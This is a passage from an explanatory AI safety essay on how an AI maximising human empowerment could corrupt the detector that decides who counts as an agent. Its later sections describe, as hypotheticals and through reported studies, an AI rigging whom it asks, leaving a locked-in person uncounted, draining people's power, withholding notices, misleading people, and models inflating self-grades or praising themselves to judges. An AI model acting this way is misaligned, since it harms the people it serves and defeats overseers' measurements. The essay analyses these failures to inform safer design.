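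The method can thus recognise an agent that takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs. It has more difficulty with an agent that changes its goal. For the triangle that switched balloons, Orseau and colleagues used a model of agents that allows for such changes. With the ordinary model, the agent explanation had a surprise of 92.1, and the method would have classified the triangle as a device. A fifth kind of goal would presumably cause the same problem, since the comparison includes only agents that want balloons. Similarly, an assistant whose model of agents includes only goals of reaching a destination might classify a woman who walks up and down a corridor to calm a baby as a device.

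The balance between the two explanations also depends on the designer's choices. If a device can be any computer program, then devices include programs that plan towards goals, so describing an agent as a device never takes a much longer description than describing it as an agent. If programs are penalised for long computations but agents are not penalised for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. To correct for this, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complex goals more heavily. Whether a borderline case such as the thermostat counts as an agent may depend on the size of that penalty.

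Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress. If it makes a single yes-or-no choice, a description of what it does is already as short as any description of its goal. Second, because the method considers only what a system actually does, it may mistake an accidental fit for a purpose, as with the rock in the pipe. Both criticisms hold for short records in an unchanging environment. A longer record in varied conditions would help with the rock, which would not fit the next pipe, but the observer would then be relying on the kind of variation that the causal test produces deliberately.

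Orseau and colleagues also assume that the system is already clearly identified and that its inputs and outputs are known. Someone must therefore decide that the triangle is one thing before asking whether it is an agent.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. The score shows how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options,

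MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(D) ] − ln(1/n)

Here D is the action the system takes, and π_β(D) is the probability of that action under a model that favours actions that better serve the goal. The number β sets how strongly the model favours them, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Because β is chosen to fit that behaviour best, a system can be clumsy and still count as goal-directed.

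In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the cheese's location perfectly predicts what each will do. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

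The same formula gives the lift a high score. If its control unit always sends the cabin to whichever of the four floors someone calls it from, the lift scores ln 4, or about 1.39, for every call. Any cut-off low enough to include the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time would also include the lift.

This measure gives a low score to the woman in the storeroom. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. That is sensible for a measure of evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but she then scores 0 for every goal outside the storeroom, however much she wants to get out. More generally, the largest possible score grows with the number and size of the decisions a system faces, so people with few options can provide little evidence that they are agents. A detector with a fixed cut-off on this score would be most likely to miss the people with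 the least power, and an AI that maximises P gains most by not counting those same people as agents.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on optimal policies in a windy gridworld with a cliff. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. When they searched over possible goals instead of specifying one, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares, which made it look strongly directed at those squares. Searching reduces the need to guess the right goal, but it can attribute a narrower goal than the system has.

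Calculating MEG requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, which the method of Orseau and colleagues does not. The score also depends on which outcomes one measures. Any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as doing what it does, and a strongly goal-directed system can score low if the measured outcomes leave out its goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment. They conclude that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for goals, not necessarily a lack of goals. A yes-or-no list of agents would lose this distinction.

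Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, and another that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. In both cases, an observer can't tell a determined mouse from one that wanders at random. The formula correctly gives a score of 0, since there is no evidence of goal-directedness, but these cases show why an assistant shouldn't treat that score as grounds for taking someone off the list of agents.

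Their example with two mice is more damaging. If the mice compete for one piece of cheese, each has to guess what the other will do. A mouse that walks away might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell. A model with a single decision-maker in a passive environment can't represent this, and models that can represent it quickly become too large to compute. A building full of people poses the same problem on a larger scale. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score only shows how well a particular formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness is not an objective property that one can measure.

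Later measures try to separate a system's motivation to reach a goal from its ability to do so. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate a system's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculate the best it could do with those abilities and compare this with what it does. Without this correction, a system that tries and fails can look indifferent to the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to walk through mazes to a goal square. The instructions always named the same kind of goal, but the model chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes became larger and more cluttered. A purely behavioural detector would therefore have rated the same system as less goal-directed in a harder maze.

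The model could also appear to have goals that nobody had given it. When the researchers put a key in a maze with no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. An observer might conclude that its goal was to collect keys, though it may only have associated keys with progress.

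### Finding boundaries in raw data

The methods so far need someone to point out a candidate or name the variables. A statistical boundary offers a way to find candidates in unlabelled data. The usual tool is the *Markov blanket*, which divides all variables into four groups. For a person in our building, the internal variables would describe what goes on in her head, the sensory variables what reaches her eyes and ears, and the active variables what she does. Everything else is external. The boundary is perfect if, given her present internal, sensory and active states, what happens to her internal state next is independent of what happens outside next:

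P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) × P(E′ | I, S, A)

I, E, S and A are the internal, external, sensory and active variables, and a prime marks the next moment. The internal and external variables influence each other only through her senses and actions.

No real boundary is perfect, so a practical method has to tolerate a little leftover mutual information between inside and outside. Unsupervised agent discovery, an experimental program for finding agents in recorded data, works in five steps:

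1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Sort the remaining variables into N clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, within a set tolerance.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything outside the cluster as external.

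The program's output is a set of clusters, which amounts to a proposal about where one agent ends and another begins. In trials on simulated controllers in a shared environment, it quickly merged agents that interacted or used the same resources. It also counted agents that behaved identically as a single agent. For instance, it would group separate solar panels together if they all responded to the sun in the same way. Both results follow from the method. Agents that interact aren't independent, so the program looks for a boundary around the whole group, and it has no statistical basis for separating copies that always move together.

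In our building, the program might merge the café owners into one agent because they work together, and might do the same to twenty lawyers because they all leave when the fire alarm sounds. Step 1 could also discard a woman who sits quietly in the storeroom. In the trials, the program needed many samples and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. Unrecorded common causes and behaviour that changes partway through the recording can also mislead it. The most basic obstacle is that nobody can record a person's internal variables directly.

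The solar panels also show that having a boundary is not enough to make something an agent. A Markov blanket separates a thing from its surroundings, and many things without goals have one. The proposal includes further steps to detect memory and infer goals from behaviour, but the program did not implement them. It can suggest boundaries between candidates, but another detector would have to determine which candidates are agents.

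### Learning from labelled examples

People can also train a model to detect agents by labelling images, sensor records or descriptions as "agent" or "not an agent". Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The model then gives each new case a number, typically between 0 and 1, and counts the case as an agent if the number exceeds a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the model misses fewer agents but wrongly counts more things that aren't agents.

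Unlike the more principled tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples lets designers who want to empower people label people, without settling whether a lift or a thermostat is an agent. The labels can also settle what counts as one agent. If the labellers mark one body at a time, the café owners count as two agents and the law firm isn't counted. But the classifier may learn any feature that happens to separate the examples of people from the other examples. If everyone in the training images was standing, it might miss a woman sitting on the storeroom floor and count a coat stand as a person.

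A classifier can also take a system's internal states as input instead of its appearance. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, trained classifiers on the activations of neural networks, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Some of the networks had learned from sparse feedback, which comes only occasionally, and others from dense feedback, which comes at almost every step. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Their classifiers therefore learned to recognise how a network had been trained, which identifies agents only to the extent that sparse feedback does indicate goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard add that such a classifier still can't identify exactly which goal a system has. For example, a player who wants to win a match may be hard to distinguish from one who wants to win it by a wide margin, even by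 their internal states.

Arghal and colleagues had more exact labels because they knew the true state of the maze in every case. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to recover that state from the language model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. Such probes could help distinguish a system that doesn't want to reach the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is. They could also help decide whether the vacuuming robot is an agent, but they can't be used on the visitor in the lobby because no one has access to the visitor's activations.

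A language model could serve as the detector. The designers would give it a definition of an agent and a written description of an entity, perhaps with pictures, and ask for a verdict or a probability. It could apply everyday knowledge of guide dogs, visitors and law firms without a separate training set for each. However, it would judge the description rather than the entity, so whoever writes the description could affect the result. For example, a lift sounds more like an agent when it is described as "a unit that selects among four destinations in response to requests". The definition matters as much, since an economist's would probably include the law firm and a biologist's would probably exclude it.

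### Agency relative to a frame

Better detectors might not resolve these disagreements. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no detector could find the true list of agents, because whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference someone chooses. They take a common account of agency with four conditions and argue that each requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

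An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall being knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. Abel and colleagues treat Kenton and colleagues' causal test as roughly a test of this second condition, and note that its result depends entirely on the choice of variables.

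An agent must also have a goal. But one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Finally, an agent must adapt to what it experiences. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive only if a change in output is enough, without a change in the rule itself. Kenton and colleagues disagree with Orseau and colleagues about AlphaGo's network for roughly this reason.

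Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument is persuasive up to a point, because every detector above needed somebody to supply variables, candidate goals, a tolerance or labels. But it doesn't show that these choices are arbitrary, as they claim. Some frames could still be better than others, even if every judgement needs one. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road.

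Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible criterion. That criterion could give the wrong answer for an empowerment objective. The simplest way to predict which contracts the law firm will sign may be to treat it as one agent, but an assistant meant to protect people from domination needs to count the lawyers separately. The objective's purpose is a better guide than predictive accuracy, and it can rule out many frames without settling every case. It clearly requires the woman in the storeroom to be on the list, but may leave the guide dog to the designers' judgement.

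An objective can therefore have one definite list of agents even though agency depends on the frame. Once the designers have fixed the boundary, the variables and the standards for goals and adaptation, whether the vacuuming robot qualifies is an ordinary factual question, and a detector can get it wrong. The designers can't avoid choosing a frame by telling a more intelligent AI to discover who the agents really are, because better evidence alone doesn't determine the frame. They also need to use the same frame when they compare scores. Otherwise P could rise merely because the assistant counted the café owners as two agents before it acted and as one afterwards, even if each count was correct in its own frame.

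## Detectors that the optimizer trains, chooses or updates

Designers who have chosen a frame still need a detector to apply it, and they will probably train one on labelled examples. The AI's score can affect that detector in several ways: it may be part of what the training maximises, engineers may use it to choose between finished detectors, or the AI may influence the examples the detector later learns from. In each case, the detector can drift towards verdicts that give the AI a high score, even if nobody intends this and the AI does not plan it.

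### One score for the detector and the assistant

Instead of applying a cut-off to the detector's output, the AI can use that number, between 0 and 1, as a weight, w. It multiplies each entity's contribution to the score by the weight, so that a doubtful case counts in part. The sum and the aggregate P then become

S = Σ w E

P = −log₂ Σ w · 2^(−ξI)

where E and I are an entity's power in bits. Soft weights are convenient because engineers can train the whole system at once. They calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would change with each parameter, and move every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the score. If the detector's parameters are among them, training will change who counts as well as what the assistant does.

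For the sum, the slope for each weight is simply E, so training raises the weight of anything that has power. For P, the slope is

−2^(−ξI) / (ln 2 · Σ w · 2^(−ξI))

This slope is negative for everyone and steepest for whoever has the least power. The table gives both slopes for A, B and C, who have 3, 2 and 0 bits, and for the lift, which has 2. All weights start at ½, and ξ is 1. Like the other figures for the building, these come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

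| Entity | Power in bits | Slope of the sum | Slope of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +3 | −0.22 |
| B | 2 | +2 | −0.44 |
| C, in the storeroom | 0 | 0 | −1.78 |
| The lift | 2 | +2 | −0.44 |

Under the sum, the lift's weight rises as fast as B's, while C's doesn't change. The score also rises with each entity's power, at a rate equal to its weight, so the assistant works hardest to empower whatever already has the most weight. Suppose a change of settings would let the lift open its front or rear doors on each floor, which would give it eight outcomes and 3 bits, while freeing C would take a locksmith. The assistant changes the settings. The lift's extra power makes its weight rise faster, and its higher weight makes the next improvement to the lift more valuable, so the weight goes to whatever is easy to empower.

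Under P, by contrast, as C's weight falls, the assistant gains less by helping her and more by lowering her weight further. Suppose A and B keep a weight of 1. When C's weight is also 1, P rises at a rate of 0.73 per bit of power she gains and 1.05 per unit of weight she loses. When her weight is 0.1, the rates are 0.21 and 3.04.

Labels partly counteract this pull. Suppose training maximises the score plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to each correct label. C's label is "agent", so it contributes ln w, which falls as her weight w falls. If the score is P and A and B stay at 1, C's weight settles at 0.85. If the engineers make the score count double, her weight settles at 0.20. If the score is the sum instead, the lift's weight settles at ½ despite its correct label, "not an agent", and the weight of a machine with 10 bits would settle at 0.9.

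Unlabelled things have less protection. If the training examples include no infants, only an infant's resemblance to labelled people keeps her weight from falling to 0 under P. A real detector also computes all its weights from shared parameters, so a change that lowers C's weight may lower the weight of everyone who sits still. Clear cases are safer, because the last step of a typical classifier multiplies the slope by w(1 − w). That factor is about 25 times as large at a weight of ½ as at 0.99, so joint training mostly changes the weights of borderline cases.

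### What stopping the gradient leaves open

Engineers can cut the connection with a stop-gradient operation. The system still uses w to calculate the score, but treats it as a constant when computing parameter updates, so only the labels train the detector. In the example, the lift's weight returns to 0 and C's to 1. This fixes the direct effect and adds almost no overhead.

Freezing the detector's parameters is not enough if the detector reads features that the AI's world model computes and training on the score still updates the world model. Training could then change the features computed for C until they resemble those of a coat on a hook, and the detector would give her a low weight even though its parameters had not changed. Heitzig and Potham warned about "convenient" world models, which they feared would lead to "wishful thinking" about how people behave. In this setup, such models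 would also distort the detector.

Stopping the gradient also does nothing if the assistant produces the verdicts as part of its output. Suppose a language model writes a list of agents and then acts on it. Writing the list is an action, and reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if a high reward followed it, even when no gradient passes through w.

Finally, the assistant's actions may affect the examples its detector later learns from. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a feedback loop in their own design, in which the AI's actions change an environment with people in it and observations of that environment feed back into the AI's models. A detector that learns from the same observations would be part of this loop.

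### Detectors that fit the data equally well

Even if the score isn't used in training, it can affect which trained detector is chosen. Suppose the labelled examples are adults who talk, all marked "agent", and chairs and printers, all marked "not an agent". A detector that has learned to recognize human bodies and one that has learned to recognize the use of language would both classify every example correctly. But they would classify an infant in the building's café who can't yet talk differently, as they would a program that books rooms and writes to suppliers.

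In this example, the infant has 1 bit of power, since she can cry or not, and the program has 4. A has 3 bits and B has 2, as before, and C is out of the building. The table includes two more detectors that fit all the labels, one that accepts either sign of agency and one that requires both.

| What the detector requires | Counted besides A and B | Sum | Mean | Minimum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
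| A human body | The infant | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| The use of language | The program | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Either | Both | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Both together | Neither | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.42 |

The language detector scores higher than the body detector under all four rules, so an engineer who broke the tie by comparing scores would drop the infant and count the program. Under P, switching from the body detector to the language detector adds 1 to the score. If the assistant kept the body detector and doubled the infant's options, it would add 0.49, and it would have to raise her from 1 bit to 4 to match the switch. When all four detectors are available, the most inclusive one scores highest under the sum and the most exclusive one scores highest under P, which matches the best lists under each rule when membership is unconstrained.

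The selection could easily happen by accident. Engineers often train several versions of a system from different random starting points and keep the one that performs best in trials. If they count the empowerment score as part of performance, they will tend to keep the version whose detector errors raise that score the most. An AI that picks its own detector from several hypotheses would do the same faster. Stopping the gradient doesn't prevent this, because the selection can happen even if the score never influenced any detector's training.

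The number of candidate detectors grows quickly with the number of cases that the labels don't settle. If the labels leave ten kinds of entity undecided, and each kind can be judged an agent or not, 1,024 combinations of verdicts fit the labels equally well. A particular training method favours certain patterns, so it will find only some of these combinations, but a search over many runs will find more.

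The score is not evidence about whether an infant is an agent, so it can't help choose between detectors that fit the labels equally well. Somebody could label some infants, if they think of it. But foreseeing which cases will matter is hard, and a detector's perfect accuracy on the labelled examples does not show where it will go wrong.

### Asking who counts

One response is to let the detector keep learning, so that people can settle new cases as they arise. The labels then come from people the AI deals with every day, and the AI may decide whom to ask, which cases to refer and how to phrase the question. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when an AI that learns its goal while pursuing it can influence what it learns.

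The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. The banker's goal is easier to achieve and has a value of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's. The same learning rule can have very different properties depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

If the parents always agree, the child's choice of parent makes no difference, and asking either one only reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, it must be possible to write the probability of each reward function R, given the AI's full history h of actions and observations, as

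P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment determines the correct goal, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment.

If the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to give either answer, the child's odds are even whichever parent she asks. This makes the process *unriggable*, meaning that the reward function the AI learns is, in expectation, the same for every policy. It is still influenceable, because her choice of parent determines the outcome whenever the two would disagree.

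If the child knows that her mother will recommend banking and her father medicine, she can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is *riggable*. She would ask her mother even if doing so cost 1 point under both goals, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Avoiding the cost would have been better by the standard of either career.

The example also applies to membership. Suppose an assistant that maximises P may ask either the receptionist or the caretaker whether C, who is locked in the storeroom, is one of the people it should count. If the two always agree, the assistant can only find out the answer. If it knows that the receptionist would say no, because C never signed in, and that the caretaker would say yes, it can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Asking the receptionist gives a score of 1.42 immediately, while asking the caretaker gives −0.46, or 0.68 once the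 assistant has freed C and given her 2 bits. An assistant that starts with no idea how either of them answers could learn to predict their answers after a few dozen questions, so a process that was unriggable on the first day might become riggable.

An unriggable process isn't necessarily safe either. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an AI that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses the goal but not the colour. The probability of learning "white should win" is one half whether or not it takes that action, so the process is unriggable. Yet the AI will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

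They also tested the parents example on a small simulated grid. The father stood one square from the agent's starting point, and the mother stood two squares away on the other side. The money was one step to the north, the doctor's stethoscope was one step to the south, and each step cost 0.1. An agent that asked nobody remained evenly split between the two goals. For comparison, they trained a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. They treated this goal as the correct one when they measured true value.

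| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Value by its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

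In the first row, the agent already knew what its mother would say but took four extra steps to get her to say it, because only a spoken answer changed its goal. In the second row, it knew that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoided both. These are tiny worlds with a learning rule that Armstrong and colleagues designed to illustrate the problem, so they show that such behaviour can be optimal, but not that it is common.

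The most worrying detector is one that behaves like the agent that asked nobody. Suppose that both the receptionist and the caretaker would say that C counts, but until one of them does, the assistant averages the score it would get if she counts and the score it would get if she doesn't. While she is locked in, that average is 0.48, and asking would reduce it to −0.46. Even if the assistant intends to free her, it expects 1.05 without asking and 0.68 if it asks. It also gains half as much from freeing her while her status is uncertain. It therefore has a reason to leave her case open for as long as possible, and nothing in the record would look like a wrong verdict.

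Armstrong and colleagues give a test for whether an instruction gives an AI an incentive to manipulate it. An AI that must maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change what it has to do, but if it must maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write that reward itself. Similarly, the assistant can't change a list based on last year's labels, but it may be able to change one based on next year's.

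Nobody can correct a fixed list, however, when it turns out to omit infants. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. They also point out that a rule such as "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent". When the question is who counts as an agent, such a rule is nearly circular, because an assistant that settles doubtful cases by asking a person must already be able to recognise a person. If its detector counts the room-booking program as a person, it might accept the program's answer.

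### When helplessness is unpleasant

People sometimes avoid awkward facts about others in a similar way. In a comment under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a man troubled by someone's helplessness. The man can help, look away or stop counting the other person, and Byrnes calls the last option "very bad".

Under P, an assistant has the same three options. It can free C, never find out whether she counts as an agent, or stop counting her as one, and the last option scores highest. Unlike the assistant, people have other motives that may hold them back, and other people who may object.

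Byrnes used the example to support a doubt about training. He would not believe that an AI would learn to care about human empowerment, rather than something similar, until he saw the exact training signal. Cannell replied that his essay made no claim about a training method. He agreed that connecting a goal to the right learned concept is a fundamental problem, but added that a selfish AI would face it too, because it would have to find itself in its own world model.

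That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. A selfish AI that loses track of its own hardware may soon break down, so someone is likely to notice the error. If an AI loses track of C, it keeps working and she is the one harmed.

Cannell's best guess about how the brain solves the problem is "correlation-guided proxy matching". A crude inborn circuit, such as a detector for roughly human shapes, is active at about the same times as some concept the brain has learned, and the correlation connects the two. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes says there is some evidence for an inborn face detector so crude that it really responds to three dark blobs in a triangle. If an AI learned to recognise people in this way, several learned concepts might match the crude signal equally well, and something would still have to choose between them.

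In a reply that Byrnes inserted in the same post, Cannell accepts that redefinition is a danger. He says any successful scheme needs a conservative model of "humanity" that prevents the AI from changing humans too much. Otherwise, the AI could absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs, "simply by redefining/changing us". He doesn't explain how to build this model or how to keep the AI's objective from shaping it.

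### Experiments on models that influence their own reward

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show language models exploiting scorers that they could influence. They concern scorers in general, not agent detectors, so they can show that training finds such weaknesses but not how strongly it would affect a list of agents. Christiano and colleagues described an earlier case in 2017, in which a simulated robotic gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

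*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) is the closest match to an AI that writes its own list. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting first prove that if one action always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most some r below 1, the best policy always takes that action, and each honest step earns at least 1 − r less.

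They then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own answers from 0 to 1. The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples. In the first condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but an external measure set the reward. The third used the external reward without self-grading. The first two conditions used identical instructions, so any difference between their results must come from the grade's effect on the reward.

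When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy was 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that the incentive to inflate grades is stronger on ambiguous tasks, because honest work is less certain to be rewarded. If that is right, similar drift would be most likely with borderline agents, but two or three tasks are thin evidence for this pattern.

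When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect the reward, the gap for summaries was 0.55, compared with 0.92 when it did. The link to reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the gap. Part of the rest may come from the external measure, ROUGE, which compares a summary's words with those of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that gives it a high grade isn't necessarily overconfident. For arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was close to zero or negative when the grade didn't affect the reward.

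Under self-grading, Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right and still inflated its grades. An assistant could likewise help many people in the building while its list of agents became steadily more convenient for it, and its visible successes would make this harder to notice. Africa and Ting caution that their models were small and that inflating a grade is an unusually simple action. Changing the verdict on who counts as an agent could be much harder, especially if a separate model produces it.

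A separate judge doesn't remove the incentive. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to predict how software environments will respond, with another model judging the predictions. It warns that the model in training can learn to praise its own predictions, which raises the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. As a safeguard, part of the reward came from a fixed rule that checked whether the prediction was correct, and self-praise earned nothing in the parts of the output that the rule covered. A similar rule could check a detector of agents in cases with an undisputed answer, such as staff who are plainly in the building. It wouldn't cover the infant or the program unless someone had settled their status.

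Other experiments use a model's own majority answer as the standard. *Co-RL* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model answers the same question several times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the average reward starts at 0.6. Training can raise it to 1 by making the model always give the wrong answer. The method often helps at first, since the most common answer is often right, but *Co-RL* found that prolonged training led to collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) lists several other studies in which models drifted towards their initial majority answer or a trivial consensus.

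A detector that labelled new entities and then trained on its own labels would be in much the same position. If it initially tended to leave out people who sit still, each update could strengthen that tendency, even without an empowerment score to reward it. With such a score, the objective might have produced the initial tendency too.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this collapse appears only when training uses many problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a small shift that strengthens its preferred answer to one problem also affects the others. With enough problems, the shift amplifies itself, and the model often ends up giving the same answer to everything. In Ding's mathematical model, the number of problems needed for collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the coupling strength between them, so doubling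 the coupling cuts the number to about a quarter. In a small language model, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

Agent detectors also classify many cases with shared parameters, so an error about one kind of entity could spread to others in the same way. Nobody has tested this, and a detector that kept receiving independent labels would have a way to correct its errors, which these models lacked. Ding also found that models that were initially confident didn't collapse. But confidence would help a detector only if its initial classifications were right, since a detector that was confident from the start that infants aren't agents would be just as stable.

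## Changing the entities that a fixed detector judges

Suppose the engineers train a good detector, freeze it, and cut every path from the score to its parameters. The detector then always gives the same verdict on the same input. But the assistant still runs the doors, lifts and lights, so it can change the verdicts by changing the people and objects that the detector judges, or by changing what reaches the detector's cameras.

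### A test that people fail when they lose power

The problem is clearest when the detector measures power itself. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* suggests that agents are systems that maintain power over the future, and a detector based on this idea might count anything with at least 1 bit of power as an agent. The objective is then circular, because the AI is supposed to increase the power of agents, but how much power something has determines whether it is an agent.

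Suppose that A has 3 bits and B has 2, as before, and that the receptionist has 1.2. She can reach two goals for certain and a third a little over half of the time. If she can no longer reach the third goal and fails to reach one of the other two 7% of the time, she has 0.9 bits and drops off the list. The table gives the scores, with ξ = 1 for P. This example does not appear in any paper, and the figures come from the formulas alone.

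| The receptionist's power | Counted? | Sum | Mean | Minimum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 bits | Yes | 7.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 bits | Yes | 6.2 | 2.07 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 1 bit | Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 bits | No | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.42 |

Giving the receptionist one extra bit of empowerment raises P from 0.30 to 0.75. Taking 0.3 bits away from her raises P to 1.42, which is higher than any amount of help could raise it. Taking power from her also raises the mean and the minimum, and lowers only the sum.

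The assistant would then have a reason to prevent her recovery, because P would fall back to 0.30 if she regained what she had lost. It would also have a reason to keep C locked in the storeroom. C has 0 bits and this detector doesn't count her, but if the caretaker let her out and she gained 2 bits, P would drop from 1.42 to 0.68. An assistant with a fixed list that omitted C would instead be indifferent to her.

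The incentive extends beyond the weakest person. Lowering B to 0.9 bits as well would leave only A on the list and raise P to 3. Lowering A below 1 bit would then empty the list. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version gives its highest possible reward when the list is empty, which with this detector means when nobody has a full bit.

A sharp cut-off does put a small barrier in the way. As the receptionist loses power, P first falls to 0.19 and jumps only when she passes below 1 bit. An AI that learns by small steps might turn back, though one that plans ahead would not. Soft weights can remove the barrier. Suppose each person's weight is

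w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(I − 1)))

where k sets how steeply the weight rises around 1 bit. With k = 5, a person's term in P, w · 2^(−I), is largest at about 1.37 bits. Anyone below that level raises P by losing power, however little she loses, and the receptionist is below it.

### Making people fail and objects pass

Detectors that measure something other than power avoid this circularity, but the assistant can often influence what they measure too. People pass the causal test only if they learn that the consequences of their actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that happen before someone settles on a policy, which she can adapt to, from later changes that she doesn't know about and so can't adapt to.

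An assistant that controls both a building and its notices can decide whether a visitor is told about a change. Suppose it swaps the functions of two lift buttons. A visitor who reads a notice about the swap will press the other button. Without a notice, she will press the old one, just as the clockwork mouse keeps rolling right. She would notice the swap after a few wrong floors, so the assistant would have to end the test early or keep swapping the buttons. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

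Keeping people ignorant also harms them directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, and its definition of disempowerment includes being led to false beliefs. In one of its examples, an assistant leads a person to mistake a forest with endangered species for degraded scrubland. Channel capacity doesn't reflect this harm, since a woman facing four doors has 2 bits whether or not she knows where they lead. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on how people would actually behave, so it does reflect the harm, but only for people on the list.

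Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to mislead people in some situations. For example, people might cooperate only because they wrongly expect others to, and this could help everyone reach more goals. The two are unsure whether such deception is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases aggregate human power by their measure. That reasoning fails if deception makes a detector stop counting someone as an agent, because the aggregate can then rise without anyone gaining power.

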